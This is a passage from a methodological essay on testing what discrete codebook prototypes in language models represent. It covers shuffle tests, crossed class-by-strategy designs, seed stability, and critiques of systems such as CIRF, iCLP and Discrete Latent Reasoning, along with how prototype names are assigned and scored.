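The correction increases the number of shuffles and problems the test needs. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so no prototype can pass unless at least 11 pass together. If only one prototype follows the class, detecting it would take more than 10,000 shuffles. The prototype would also have to be active on enough problems. If it is active on only five of the 200, all from algebra, it would fail even if it were the only one tested, because chance produces a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. To pass as the only finding among 512, it would have to be active on at least 14 problems from one class and none from the other. A study with a few dozen problems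 can't establish much about individual prototypes in a large codebook.

The last step is to test the remaining prototypes on problems that were not used to select them. The prototypes with the strongest associations out of 512 usually look strong partly by chance, so their associations will be weaker on new data. The researcher should state the prediction beforehand ("prototype 37 is active more often on algebra") and keep near-duplicates, such as the same problem with different numbers, together in either the selection set or the test set.

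### Crossing classes with strategies

A prototype can pass all of these tests for the label "strategy" and still have nothing to do with strategy. Suppose the 200 problems have the following solutions:

| | Solved directly | Solved by induction |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 90 | 10 |
| Combinatorics | 10 | 90 |

If a prototype is active on all algebra problems and nothing else, a researcher who guesses "direct" when it is active and "induction" when it isn't will be right on 90 algebra problems and 90 combinatorics problems, which is 90% accuracy. The correlation would pass a shuffling test, remain significant after correction for multiple tests, and appear again in new problems drawn in the same proportions. But the prototype only identifies the class, which happens to predict the strategy.

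In a balanced sample, with 50 problems in each of the four cells, the same guess is right for 50 algebra problems and 50 combinatorics problems. Accuracy falls to 50%, no better than tossing a coin. This is a crossed design, in which problems of the same class have solutions by different strategies, and the same strategy appears in different classes. Here is how it treats three possible prototypes:

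| Prototype is active on | Accuracy on strategy, original sample | Accuracy on strategy, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| All algebra problems | 90% | 50% |
| Direct solutions in algebra only | 95% | 75% |
| All direct solutions | 100% | 100% |

In the original sample the three are hard to distinguish, especially with some noise. The balanced sample separates them. The prototype in the middle row separates the strategies perfectly in algebra and not at all in combinatorics, but its overall 75% could be mistaken for a sign of a somewhat unreliable strategy prototype. Researchers should therefore report how often a prototype is active in every cell. They can also fit the guessing rule on one class and test it on the other.

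One can also balance the cells without discarding data, by keeping all 200 problems and giving each cell equal weight. This also brings the algebra prototype down to 50%. But half the result then depends on the 20 problems in the two small cells. If a prototype is active on none of the ten problems in a cell, its true rate there could still be as high as about 26%, by the usual 95% limit.

Another option is to shuffle strategy labels only among problems of the same class. Each class then keeps its 90 to 10 split, so the algebra prototype still scores 90% in every shuffle, and the observed 90% is no better than chance. An unrestricted shuffle would give about 50%, which would make the observed 90% look like evidence that the prototype follows the strategy.

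An even better approach is to fill the cells deliberately by solving the same problem both ways. The formula $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$ has a direct proof by pairing and a proof by induction. In combinatorics, a set of $n$ elements has $2^n$ subsets. The direct proof uses the fact that each element is either in or out of a subset, and the inductive proof uses the fact that each new element doubles the number of subsets. Four solutions like these vary the strategy within each class while keeping the problem fixed.

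Some cells will stay empty because some strategies don't suit some problems, such as induction for solving $3x + 2 = 11$. The design can only compare strategies on problems where more than one is a realistic option, and its conclusions hold only for those problems. If the model chooses its own method, it may choose induction for the harder problems, which would make difficulty another confounder. Instructing it to use a given method solves this, but a prototype could then respond to the word "induction" in the prompt, so it is safer to leave prompt tokens out of the record.

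### Separating the class from the task

Class and task are similarly hard to distinguish when all the algebra problems come from one dataset. Suppose a prototype is active on 80% of algebra problems and 5% of geometry problems in a dataset where every question is a short instruction with symbols, such as "Solve for $x$". The prototype could represent algebra or the way this dataset presents algebra.

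To find out, the researcher freezes the codebook, the rule for counting a prototype as active, and the proposed name, and applies all three to a new dataset in a different format, such as word problems. The new dataset needs both algebra and geometry, so that the format alone can't explain a difference. Three outcomes might look like this:

| Algebra / geometry, symbolic format | Algebra / geometry, word problems | Interpretation |
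|---|---|---|
| 80% / 5% | 75% / 6% | Class-consistent in both formats |
| 80% / 5% | 5% / 5% | Task-specific: absent from the new task |
| 80% / 5% | 70% / 70% | Task-specific: means something else there |

Similar rates in the two datasets don't quite establish that a prototype means the same thing in both. In the first row, the prototype might follow equations in the symbolic dataset and references to money in the word problems, if the algebra word problems are about prices. A stronger check is to write a description of the prototype from the first dataset, have someone use it to predict which of the new problems activate the prototype, and only then look at the activations.

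Hard selection can also mislead, because it always selects a prototype, even when none matches well. If the new hidden states lie far from every prototype, the nearest one may be nearest by accident. The researcher should compare the distances with those in the original dataset before interpreting a prototype's recurrence or absence.

An analysis that combines several datasets should shuffle class labels only within each dataset. This preserves any link between dataset and class, so a prototype that only tracks the dataset should match the real labels no better than the shuffled ones. But if each dataset contains only one class, shuffling within datasets changes nothing, and no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of class from the effect of dataset.

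### Coding tasks and the reasoning they call for

A study of AI coding shows how closely task and reasoning can be linked in real data. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,376 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a smaller model trained to imitate it. The traces came from four tasks: writing code, predicting a program's output without running it, debugging, and translating between programming languages. Other language models divided each trace into spans and labelled each span with one of eight actions, such as "solution design" or "verification".

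The researchers computed 57 features from these sequences, including the share of each action, where in the trace it occurred, and which actions tended to follow each other. They then trained two standard classifiers to predict the task from these features alone, without the task description or the final answer.

| Traces from | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.1% | 86.4% |
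| Smaller R1 model | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, trained on R1-0528 | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| GLM-5.1, trained on R1-0528 | 84.5% | 83.8% |

Random guessing would give 25%, and always guessing debugging, the largest group for R1-0528, would give about 30%. The result is strong compared with these baselines, and it carries over to models whose traces the classifiers had never seen. The form of the reasoning therefore reveals the task, but we can't tell from this whether the features capture a strategy that a model could have chosen differently or simply what each task demands.

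The data can't separate the task from the strategy, because each task comes from a single dataset with its own prompt. Output prediction, for example, goes with a pattern that Yin and colleagues call state tracing, in which the model follows the program's variables step by step. For R1-0528, the pattern's signature appears in 45.9% of output-prediction traces and 2.2% of the others. But following the variables is nearly the task itself. The task also requires an output value, so its traces are unlikely to include "code construction", whichever strategy the model uses.

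The way the researchers selected patterns adds to the difficulty. They kept a pattern only if it was more common in one task than in the others by a set margin, and this guaranteed some task-specificity. The features also include two measures of length, which varies greatly between tasks. In a later experiment with the standard prompts, R1-0528 produced about 14,900 tokens per code-writing problem and 1,700 per output-prediction problem. But length probably isn't the main explanation, since the most informative features were mostly the shares of design, planning, understanding and verification.

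If someone trained a codebook on these traces, a prototype for "debugging" and a prototype for "check the evidence, fix, check again" would be active on mostly the same inputs. A crossed version of the study would need several strategies within each task. For example, a model asked for the output of a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 can follow the running total or recognise the sum and use the pairing formula. In debugging, it can trace a variable until the value goes wrong or compare the code with its specification. Testing the classifiers on a second dataset for each task would also show how much their accuracy depends on the original datasets.

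In another part of the study, Yin and colleagues hold the task fixed and compare traces that a panel of models and human annotators judged valid or invalid. When the smaller R1 model wrote code, 46.6% of valid traces contained a sequence of verification, planning and renewed verification, compared with 19.6% of invalid ones. The task can't explain this difference. The comparison shows that reasoning structure varies within a task, as a crossed design requires, although validity isn't itself a strategy.

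### Comparing with a random codebook

Comparing the AMI with its value under shuffled labels can't show whether training the codebook made any difference. Suppose the hidden states for algebra lie mostly in one region and those for combinatorics in another. If 512 arbitrary vectors are scattered over both regions, most of them will each be nearest to problems from a single class. Their AMI will be well above zero, and the shuffle test will confirm that the dependence is real. But the dependence comes from the language model's hidden states, so any reasonably spread-out codebook would show it.

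The relevant control is therefore a random codebook of the same size, put through the same procedure. One way to build it is to use 512 randomly chosen hidden states as prototypes. Vectors drawn without regard to the hidden states make a weaker control, because nearly all inputs may end up closest to the same few. Suppose the trained codebook has an AMI of 0.40 and a hundred random ones range from 0.35 to 0.42. The hidden states then contain information about class, but training the codebook hasn't organised it any better than random selection did. If the codebook is part of the model, as in the system of Zheng and colleagues, a fair comparison would fix the random prototypes and train everything else as usual.

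Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used a related control that randomises the language model instead of the codebook. They trained SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model, and on a copy with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatically written feature descriptions could still score well on the random copy. The two models differed in whether the same features came back when the researchers trained the SAE again.

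### Training again from another seed

Training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. If prototype 37 represents induction in one run and nothing like it appears in another run with a different seed, it is hard to argue that the codebook has uncovered a fixed list of strategies in the model.

The order of prototypes is arbitrary, so prototype 37 in one run may correspond to prototype 210 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, solve this by pairing each feature with exactly one partner, choosing the pairs that maximise average cosine similarity. They count a feature as shared if matching by the weights that detect it and matching by the weights that write it back both give the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

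Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small open model, with the same data in the same order shared only 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

Gerasimov and colleagues studied 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They estimated how often each feature reappeared in the other 95 runs, again with a threshold of 0.7, and found that 52% reappeared in at least 95% of runs while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average reappearance rate was around 75%. This is well above the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the models, layers, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.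 With more training, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off near 8% after ten billion tokens.

Stability also depended on the type of SAE. The figures above are for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. An older type, which penalises the total strength of the features like the SAE described earlier, had 81% stable features and 0.3% unstable ones at similar sparsity. But it reconstructed the hidden states less accurately, explaining 83% of their variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

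An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. If hidden states were spread evenly around a circle, a codebook with three prototypes might place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in one run and at 60, 180 and 300 in another. Both sets would represent the circle equally well, but each prototype would be 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would match. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the unstable features rarely reappeared individually but occupied much the same lower-dimensional region in every run. If strategies also blend into each other, the region may be real even though the boundaries between prototypes differ by chance from run to run.

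Stability doesn't prove that a prototype follows a strategy either. The stable features in GPT-2 ranged from single words to broader concepts, and a prototype for algebra, or for a phrase in the prompt, could easily return in every run. There is a stronger case for discounting unstable features. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, and removing them did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. *Position* also reports that, in synthetic data with known features, agreement between runs was a good guide to how well the learned features matched the known ones.

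This evidence all comes from SAEs with thousands of features, so we can't use it to predict how stable a codebook of 512 strategy prototypes would be. The matching method may also need to change, because Kayan and Zhang's prototypes point in such similar directions that, at a threshold of 0.7, every one would match every other even within a single run. Subtracting their average first would make the comparison more meaningful.

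Codebooks trained together with other components are also hard to compare across runs, because each run may use different coordinates. In Zheng and colleagues' published formula, rotating the queries and the prototypes together leaves all the mixing weights unchanged, and the refiner could learn to undo the rotation. Two equivalent codebooks might then look unrelated when compared vector by vector. It is better to match these prototypes by the problems that activate them, using one set of problems for the matching and another to check whether the matched prototypes follow the same strategy.

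## What do prototypes made from written reasoning steps stand for?

Some researchers build prototypes from written solutions, so that people can read what went into each one. A language model then learns to write the prototypes' numbers instead of the text. This is meant to save time, since a number takes one token and a written step may take fifty. Lee and colleagues' system, CIRF, provides the clearest evidence that such prototypes have a meaning, because many can be given plain names such as "addition".

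### From a written solution to a list of labels

Lee and colleagues start with solutions that two larger models wrote for five training sets. Three of these (GSM8K, SVAMP and MultiArith) contain arithmetic word problems. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and Coin Flip asks a model to keep track of a coin. Suppose a basket holds 4 red and 6 green peaches, and the question is how many peaches three baskets hold. A two-step solution goes through the system like this:

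1. A program cuts the solution at its step markers, giving "4 + 6 = 10" and "10 × 3 = 30" as separate segments.
2. An outside embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns each segment into a vector $z_j$. It places segments with similar text close together.
3. The program subtracts the average of the question's $m$ segments from each of them:

$$z'_j = z_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k.$$

4. A small network re-encodes the results, and balanced clustering gives the codebook its starting prototypes.
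5. Training with the loss of van den Oord and colleagues adjusts the prototypes. Each segment then receives the number of its prototype as a label.
6. Each label becomes a new token in the vocabulary of a language model, such as Qwen3-8B. The token's vector starts out as a rescaled copy of the prototype.
7. Another prompt asks a language model to state the result of each step as briefly as possible. Fine-tuning then teaches Qwen3-8B to write the first label, 10, the second label, 30, and the final answer.

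The clustering in step 4 gives every segment a weight for each prototype, with larger weights for closer prototypes. It then rescales the weights repeatedly until each segment's weights sum to one and all prototypes have the same total. Suppose four segments have weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 for the first of two prototypes, and the remainder for the second. The prototypes' totals are 2.4 and 1.6. Rescaling brings both totals to 2 and lowers the third segment's weight for the first prototype to about 0.44, so the segment is assigned to the second prototype even though it is closer to the first. This keeps nearly all the segments from being assigned to a few prototypes, but it can also split a common operation between several prototypes.

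Qwen3-8B with CIRF is faster but less accurate than the same model trained to write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, it takes 0.84 seconds per problem instead of 4.83 and scores 71.2% instead of 90.7%.

### What the named labels cover

To interpret the labels, Lee and colleagues looked at segments assigned to frequent ones and named what the segments had in common:

| Name | Segments | One of the segments shown |
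|---|---|---|
| Choose answer | 3,528 | the best option is (C) dribble |
| Commonsense | 3,335 | a beach is an outdoor location, often very bright |
| Multiplication/division | 3,051 | 16 × 2 = 32 pairs |
| Addition | 2,745 | 4 red peaches + 6 green peaches = 10 peaches |
| Subtraction | 2,635 | 28 − 15 = 13 |

They conclude that the labels are "neither arbitrary identifiers nor surface-level syntactic patterns". Arbitrary groups wouldn't look so coherent, so the first claim is well supported. The claim about syntax is doubtful, because every addition segment in their table contains a plus sign, every subtraction segment contains a minus sign, and all three examples for multiplication/division are multiplications with the same symbol.

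The names also depend on the datasets. "Choose answer" and "commonsense" may be specific to CommonsenseQA, the only multiple-choice set among the five, because all six of their examples look like answers to its questions. "Commonsense" hardly describes an operation, since its segments state facts about attics, beaches and army captains and have little else in common. Coin Flip supplied 20,000 of the 38,334 training questions, but none of the five labels in the table concerns coins. The smallest codebook had 32 labels, so at least 27 remain unnamed and may be harder to interpret.

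The five are readable partly because the embedding model had already grouped the segments by similarity of text. A person who reads a group and finds its members similar is mostly confirming that the model grouped similar text together.

Codebook size affects which operations get their own label. Average accuracy rose with the number of labels up to a moderate size and then fell. Lee and colleagues suggest that a small codebook merges different operations, while a large one splits similar operations and leaves each label with fewer examples. The label vectors fit this explanation. The two most similar vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.76 with 32 labels and 0.94 with 2,048. Some increase is expected, though, because the larger codebook has about two million pairs of vectors and the smaller one has 496.

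### An operation is smaller than a strategy

An operation takes some inputs and produces one intermediate result. A strategy determines which operations to use and in what order. The peach problem has at least two solutions:

- Find the contents of one basket and multiply: 4 + 6 = 10, then 10 × 3 = 30.
- Count each colour separately and add: 4 × 3 = 12, 6 × 3 = 18, then 12 + 18 = 30.

Both solutions use addition and multiplication, so neither label distinguishes them, but the first has the sequence "add, multiply" and the second has "multiply, multiply, add". If CIRF represents strategies, it therefore does so in sequences of labels. Yin and colleagues looked for recurring sequences of actions in coding traces. Lee and colleagues find that problems with longer sequences are harder to answer directly, but they don't test whether particular sequences correspond to strategies.

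A label also leaves out the purpose of an operation. One subtraction segment computes how much more money Betty needs for a wallet, and another computes the amount left for insurance. Both have the same label, though a teacher might regard them as different kinds of reasoning.

### What subtracting the average removes

The subtraction in step 3 is there to stop labels from following the topic of a question. Imagine embeddings with just two numbers, the first for the topic and the second for the operation, with 1 for addition and 3 for multiplication:

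| Problem | Addition step | Multiplication step | Average | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaches | (5, 1) | (5, 3) | (5, 2) | (0, −1) and (0, 1) |
| Wallets | (−4, 1) | (−4, 3) | (−4, 2) | (0, −1) and (0, 1) |

The vectors no longer reflect the topic, and steps with the same operation have the same vector. However, in a peach problem whose only steps are three additions, each step would have the vector (0, 0), so an addition's vector can depend on the steps around it.

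More importantly, the subtraction removes whatever all of a solution's steps have in common, which can include the strategy. Suppose a third number were 1 in every step of a solution that works backwards from a total, and 0 in every step of other solutions. It would be 0 everywhere after subtraction. Only strategies that show up as differences between steps can remain, so the method favours operations.

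In an appendix, Lee and colleagues measure how strongly the labels depend on which question a segment came from. They use adjusted mutual information, where 0 means no more dependence than chance, and a codebook of 128 labels:

| Vector used for each segment | Adjusted mutual information with the question | Different labels per question |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding as it is | 0.113 | 3.28 |
| Minus the embedding of the question | 0.043 | 4.03 |
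| Minus the average of the question's segments | 0.000 | 4.55 |

Subtracting the average evidently works as intended. But labels drawn at random would also score 0, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the labels correspond to operations.

Low adjusted mutual information with the question doesn't rule out dependence on the dataset either. Suppose two datasets each have 1,000 questions with five steps per question, and the steps in each dataset are labelled at random from a separate half of the 128 labels. Any label would then identify the dataset with certainty. Yet adjusted mutual information with the question would be only about 0.01, because five steps are too few to show that a question's labels come from only half the codebook. Centring also tends to push the steps of one question apart, which could cancel an effect that small. Comparing the labels with the datasets would test this directly.

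### Does the fine-tuned model keep the meaning?

The table of names describes how the embedding model and codebook labelled steps that other models had written. Qwen3-8B could learn to use the same labels differently. Its output can be used to check this, because it writes a result after each label. In the peach problem, for example, the addition label fits if the model writes 10 after it. If the model often writes that label before a difference or a product, the label has lost its original meaning. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the labels match the results.

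They do report that in more than 70% of examples, the label sequence alone was enough for the model to produce the correct answer. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model can answer many questions without any reasoning. To shorten the output further, they also removed the written results whose loss did the least harm, using a mild and a stronger setting:

| What Qwen3-8B writes | GSM8K | Coin Flip | CommonsenseQA |
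|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning in text | 90.7% | 98.7% | 84.8% |
| Labels and all results | 71.2% | 83.2% | 87.0% |
| Labels and results, mild pruning | 64.7% | 62.3% | 86.8% |
| Labels and results, stronger pruning | 54.7% | 62.5% | 87.0% |
| Answer only, without fine-tuning | 17.7% | 34.8% | 77.7% |

Pruning lowers accuracy by up to 16.5 points on GSM8K and about 21 on Coin Flip, where the model has to remember the coin's state from step to step. These losses make sense if a label names an operation, because "add, multiply" leaves out the numbers. On CommonsenseQA, pruning doesn't lower accuracy, but the model gets 78% right with no reasoning. A label such as "commonsense" gives little information about which option is correct, so the answer probably comes from the question and what the model already knows. So a sequence of labels can be "sufficient" because the problem requires little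 else.

Testing whether the content of the labels matters requires a control whose labels don't match the steps. The closest thing in the CIRF experiments is a version called "random", which averages 68.4% on the five tasks, compared with 84.4% for the full system, and falls to 35.3% on GSM8K. The description is too brief to show exactly what was random. In one comparison the version is described as using random vectors in place of the segment embeddings, and in another as starting both the codebook and the token vectors at random. Starting only the codebook at random gives 83.9%, and starting only the token vectors at random gives 82.7%. Since those changes lower the average by only 0.5 and 1.7 points separately, they would be unlikely to lower it by 16 together, so the 68.4% probably comes from labels that had little to do with the steps.

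Even so, random labels make a poor control. The model can't predict them from the question, so it has to learn to write noise in the middle of its solution. This could lower accuracy even if meaningful labels didn't help.

The version with uncentred embeddings is more informative. Its labels follow the topic more closely, which the model can already get from the question, but it scores only 42.1% on GSM8K. Subtracting the average raises this to 71.2%, so the way the system groups steps clearly matters. But this doesn't show that the model needs labels that identify which steps are additions. The centred labels also differ more within each solution, so they may help only by marking where one step ends and the next begins. A better control would keep the written results but number the steps 1, 2, 3, or use one label for all of them. If accuracy stayed near 84%, the names of the operations would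 not matter to the model's performance. Lee and colleagues report neither this comparison nor one with the labels shuffled between steps.

### How much a prototype can hold

Other systems turn different pieces of text into prototypes. *Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed chunks of 16 tokens with prototypes, regardless of where the steps begin and end. *iCLP* (Chen and Niu, 2026) uses another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write a short plan for each step, then turns the plan into prototypes. Discrete Latent Reasoning, the system in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), renders an entire solution as an image, compresses the image into vectors with a text-recognition model, and replaces those vectors with prototypes.

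These choices limit what the prototypes can stand for. Choosing one of $K$ entries conveys at most $\log_2 K$ bits:

| System | Piece of text | Prototypes for that piece | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRF | One step | 1 of 32 to 256 | 5 to 8 bits |
| Token Assorted | 16 tokens | 1 of 1,024 | 10 bits |
| iCLP | Plan for one step | 6 of 2,048 | 66 bits |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning | Entire grade-school solution | about 6.5 of 10,000 | about 86 bits |

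A single CIRF label can't record a calculation such as 5,200 − 4,940, because specifying two arbitrary four-digit numbers takes about 26 bits, more than one label can hold. The numbers have to come from the question or the written results. Six iCLP prototypes can form enough combinations to give nearly every plan a different one. If they do, each prototype might represent only part of a plan.

Su and colleagues found that their prototypes work best alongside text. They fine-tuned Llama models on solutions in which prototypes replaced a varying amount of the text at the beginning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 80.1% with full text to 84.1%. Across all the mathematics tests and three model sizes, responses were 17% shorter on average. When prototypes replaced all of the reasoning, GSM8K accuracy fell to 19.9%, not far above the 11.8% of a model trained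 on solutions without any reasoning.

Su and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of connecting new tokens to the language the model already knows. Another reason could be that short codes lose detail from the text they replace. Less is lost when the wording is highly regular, as in the ProntoQA logic puzzles, where Su and colleagues' model reached 100% accuracy with responses of about 8 tokens, compared with 93 for written reasoning.

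All of these are measurements of accuracy and length. To explain why the method helps, Su and colleagues compare attention weights on two example questions. Their model attends more to numbers and to words like "earns" than a model trained on full text does. This comparison doesn't show what any prototype stands for, and Su and colleagues don't name any prototypes in the main text of the paper.

### Plans that cluster by category

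The prototypes in iCLP come closest to strategies by design, because each group of six is made from a written instruction about what to do next. The fine-tuned model writes six prototypes before each step, then writes the step itself in ordinary text. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scores 74.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 57.4% when trained on plans in words. The prototypes can't contain more information than the written plans they come from, so the gain must have another cause, such as prototypes being easier to learn.

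Chen and Niu averaged the prototypes in each plan the model generated for 200 MATH test questions. Heat maps show that plans for the same category of problem, such as geometry, tend to be similar, and that plans for different categories become more alike by the third and fourth steps. The authors interpret this later similarity as general knowledge that the model reuses across subjects. Unlike the table of CIRF labels, this evidence comes from prototypes that the fine-tuned model generated itself, on questions outside its training set.

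But they only illustrate these patterns, without giving a statistic or a comparison with shuffled categories. They also plot the high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE and treat the clusters' arrangement around a common centre as meaningful. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together but doesn't preserve the distances between clusters, so this arrangement is weak evidence of a shared core.

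The patterns may well come from the text. Before training a codebook, Chen and Niu used MiniLM, a small sentence-embedding model, to find both patterns in the written plans. Their codebook's encoder is an earlier version of MiniLM. Plans for geometry problems mention geometrical objects, and later steps in any subject often describe simplifying an expression or stating the answer. Prototypes that preserved this wording would reproduce the heat maps, whether or not they also captured a way of solving problems.

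Chen and Niu asked DeepSeek-V3 for up to 20 solutions per question, told it not to repeat an earlier chain of plans, and kept the solutions with correct answers. A better test could use these solutions in a crossed design, with several strategies for the same question.

### Turning prototypes back into text

A decoder that rebuilds the original text offers another way to interpret prototypes, without naming each one. Su and colleagues suggest that their decoder could ease safety concerns about reasoning that people can't read. But the decoder also receives a representation of the question. If the decoded text mentions Mark and his 50 dollars, those details may come from the question, and the prototype could stand only for "state the starting amount".

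The decoder in Discrete Latent Reasoning receives only the prototypes, so it can't copy numbers from the question. One problem asks how many slices each of two people gets from 9 pizzas with 10 slices each. The decoder writes that 10 × 9 = 90 and 90 / 2 = 45, and concludes that there were 45 people at the party. The prototypes must carry at least some of these numbers, which is good evidence that they hold information about the solution. But this also makes them less like strategies, because a general strategy for sharing things equally wouldn't include the number 90.

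Other decoded solutions change Eliza to Ethan, Tom to Sarah and metres to miles. Chang and colleagues regard these as harmless errors and argue that the prototypes preserve the mathematical logic while discarding trivial details. In several of their examples, the calculations lead to the right answer. In one, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The reference solution first finds the number of sprints, 3 × 3 = 9, and then the distance, 9 × 60 = 540. The decoded text instead calculates 3 × 60 = 180 and then 180 × 3 = 540. CIRF would probably label both solutions "multiply, multiply", although their intermediate steps differ. The decoded text shows this difference, but we can't tell whether it came from the language model or the decoder.

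In one problem, planting a lemon tree costs 90 dollars, and the tree produces 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for 1.50 dollars each. The question is how many years it takes to start earning money. The decoded solution multiplies the planting cost by the price of a lemon and then by 12. This calculation makes no sense, but the model's answer, 1, is correct. Either the prototypes contained better reasoning that the decoder garbled, or the model reached the answer without sound reasoning in the prototypes. Chang and colleagues attribute the error to noise in reconstructing the numbers, which assumes the first explanation.

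Part of the readability comes from training here too. During reinforcement learning, the system decodes the model's prototypes and gives the resulting text to a second language model along with the question. The first model receives an extra reward if the second answers correctly, which favours prototypes that decode into useful text. But because the second model has the question, it can answer correctly despite a wrong name in the text, and it may solve easy problems without help. Removing the reward lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 63.3% to 59.6% and made no difference on MultiArith, so the reward seems to help on some tasks.

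Chang and colleagues measured accuracy, the number of prototypes, and the effect of stopping the model early, which lowered accuracy by 12.4 points on average when they allowed only four prototypes. They illustrated the decoding with individual examples, but did not count how many decoded equations across a whole test set are correct and lead to the model's answer. To interpret a single prototype, one could replace it with another and see which words or numbers change in the decoded text. This would show only how the prototype affects the decoder's output, because the decoder and the language model learn separately how to use the prototypes.

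## If people can name a prototype, does the name say what it does?

The labels in CIRF were easy to name because people could read the written steps behind each one. Most codebooks summarise hidden states, which nobody can read, so a researcher has to collect the inputs that activate a prototype and guess what they have in common. The name is then a prediction about inputs the researcher hasn't looked at yet, and it may be wrong. Even a name that fits all of those inputs may not correctly describe what the prototype does in the model.

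### How a prototype gets a name and a score

To name a prototype, a person or a language model reads passages in which it is active and writes a short description. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, a prototype is active mainly around words like "candle", "matches" and "lighters", which suggests it has something to do with fire.

To score the description, a researcher gives it to a second language model along with new passages. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three such tests for SAE features, which would also work for prototypes. In simulation, the second model predicts how active the feature will be on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, a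 program highlights some tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Researchers often summarize detection and fuzzing results with the AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 if the model is guessing.

These tests can reward names that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that develops such tests, points out that a simulator can mark the word "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. Detection has a similar weakness if the passages that don't activate the feature are chosen at random. Suppose a prototype is active on proofs by induction. The name "mathematical proof" would separate those proofs perfectly from news stories and recipes. If the other passages were direct proofs of the same theorems, the name would do no better than chance. To test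 a strategy name, a researcher therefore needs solutions to the same problems that use other strategies, as in the crossed design.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Namers often read only the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Suppose a prototype is active on 100 of 1,000 solutions, and 200 of the 1,000 use induction. The ten strongest activations are all on inductive proofs, so the namer writes "induction". But only 40 of the 100 solutions use induction:

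| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many of the ten strongest examples fit the name? | 100% |
| How many of all active examples fit it? (precision) | 40% |
| How many inductive solutions activate the prototype? (recall) | 20% |

The prototype is active on inductive solutions twice as often as chance predicts, so the name has some basis, but it is wrong for most of the solutions on which the prototype is active. If ten active examples were chosen at random, the probability that all ten would be inductive is less than 1 in 10,000. EleutherAI's version of detection reduces this problem by drawing active examples from each tenth of the activation range, from weakest to strongest.

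A prototype under hard selection is either on or off, so it has no weak activations to overlook, which Tamkin and colleagues count as an advantage of codebooks. But some inputs lie much closer to the prototype than others, and a namer who sorts by distance can still overlook the distant ones. Two hidden states within 0.1 of a prototype can be at most 0.2 apart, so they will probably look alike to the namer, while two states at a distance of 1 can be 2 apart. If a model always activates the eight most similar prototypes, the eighth is fully on even when it matches poorly.

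### A test where the true states are known

Tamkin and colleagues' experiments are the strongest early evidence that prototype names can be accurate. Their retrained models have a codebook on every attention head, every feed-forward block, or both. Each codebook has 10,000 prototypes by default.

The codebooks cost some accuracy. The table shows the versions that they analysed in detail, next to the same models trained without codebooks:

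| Model and measure | Without codebooks | With codebooks |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, children's stories: next token correct | 59.3% | 57.9% |
| 24 layers, Wikipedia articles: next token correct | 50.5% | 46.7% |
| Four layers, state machine: next token correct | 46.4% | 45.3% |
| Four layers, state machine: valid moves | 96.8% | 63.7% |

In a summary for the research organisation FAR.AI, Tamkin and colleagues say that codebooks usually reduce next-token accuracy by less than 5%. That holds here if 5% means percentage points. But the 24-layer model, with 410 million parameters, loses 3.8 points, which makes it about as accurate as a 160-million-parameter model without codebooks.

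The state machine gives the clearest test of whether a prototype's name describes what it does, because the researchers built the machine and know the right answer at every step. It has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each can move to ten others with equal probability. The language model receives a run such as 18, 00, 39 as the single digits 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit, the model has to work out which digits belong together and which state the machine is in.

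The researchers trained a model with one active prototype per codebook and found prototypes that matched single states. One, for example, was active on the 0 in state 40. On average, when a state prototype was active, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time. For the best single neuron, with a threshold that caught equally many cases, the figure was 70.5%.

They also tested whether the names predicted the prototypes' effects. For 500 random moves, they replaced the active prototypes with those for a different state. The model's next-token prediction then shifted almost entirely to what would follow the other state. A test of use requires this kind of specific prediction. The effect was much smaller when they replaced the prototypes in only one feed-forward layer, so the state depends on prototypes in several layers together.

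However, the model in this experiment, which uses one active prototype per codebook, makes valid moves only 63.7% of the time, compared with 95.8% when 128 are active. The analysis therefore explains a model that is much worse at the task than the original. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge more generally that retraining produces a new network, and that the explanation applies to that network.

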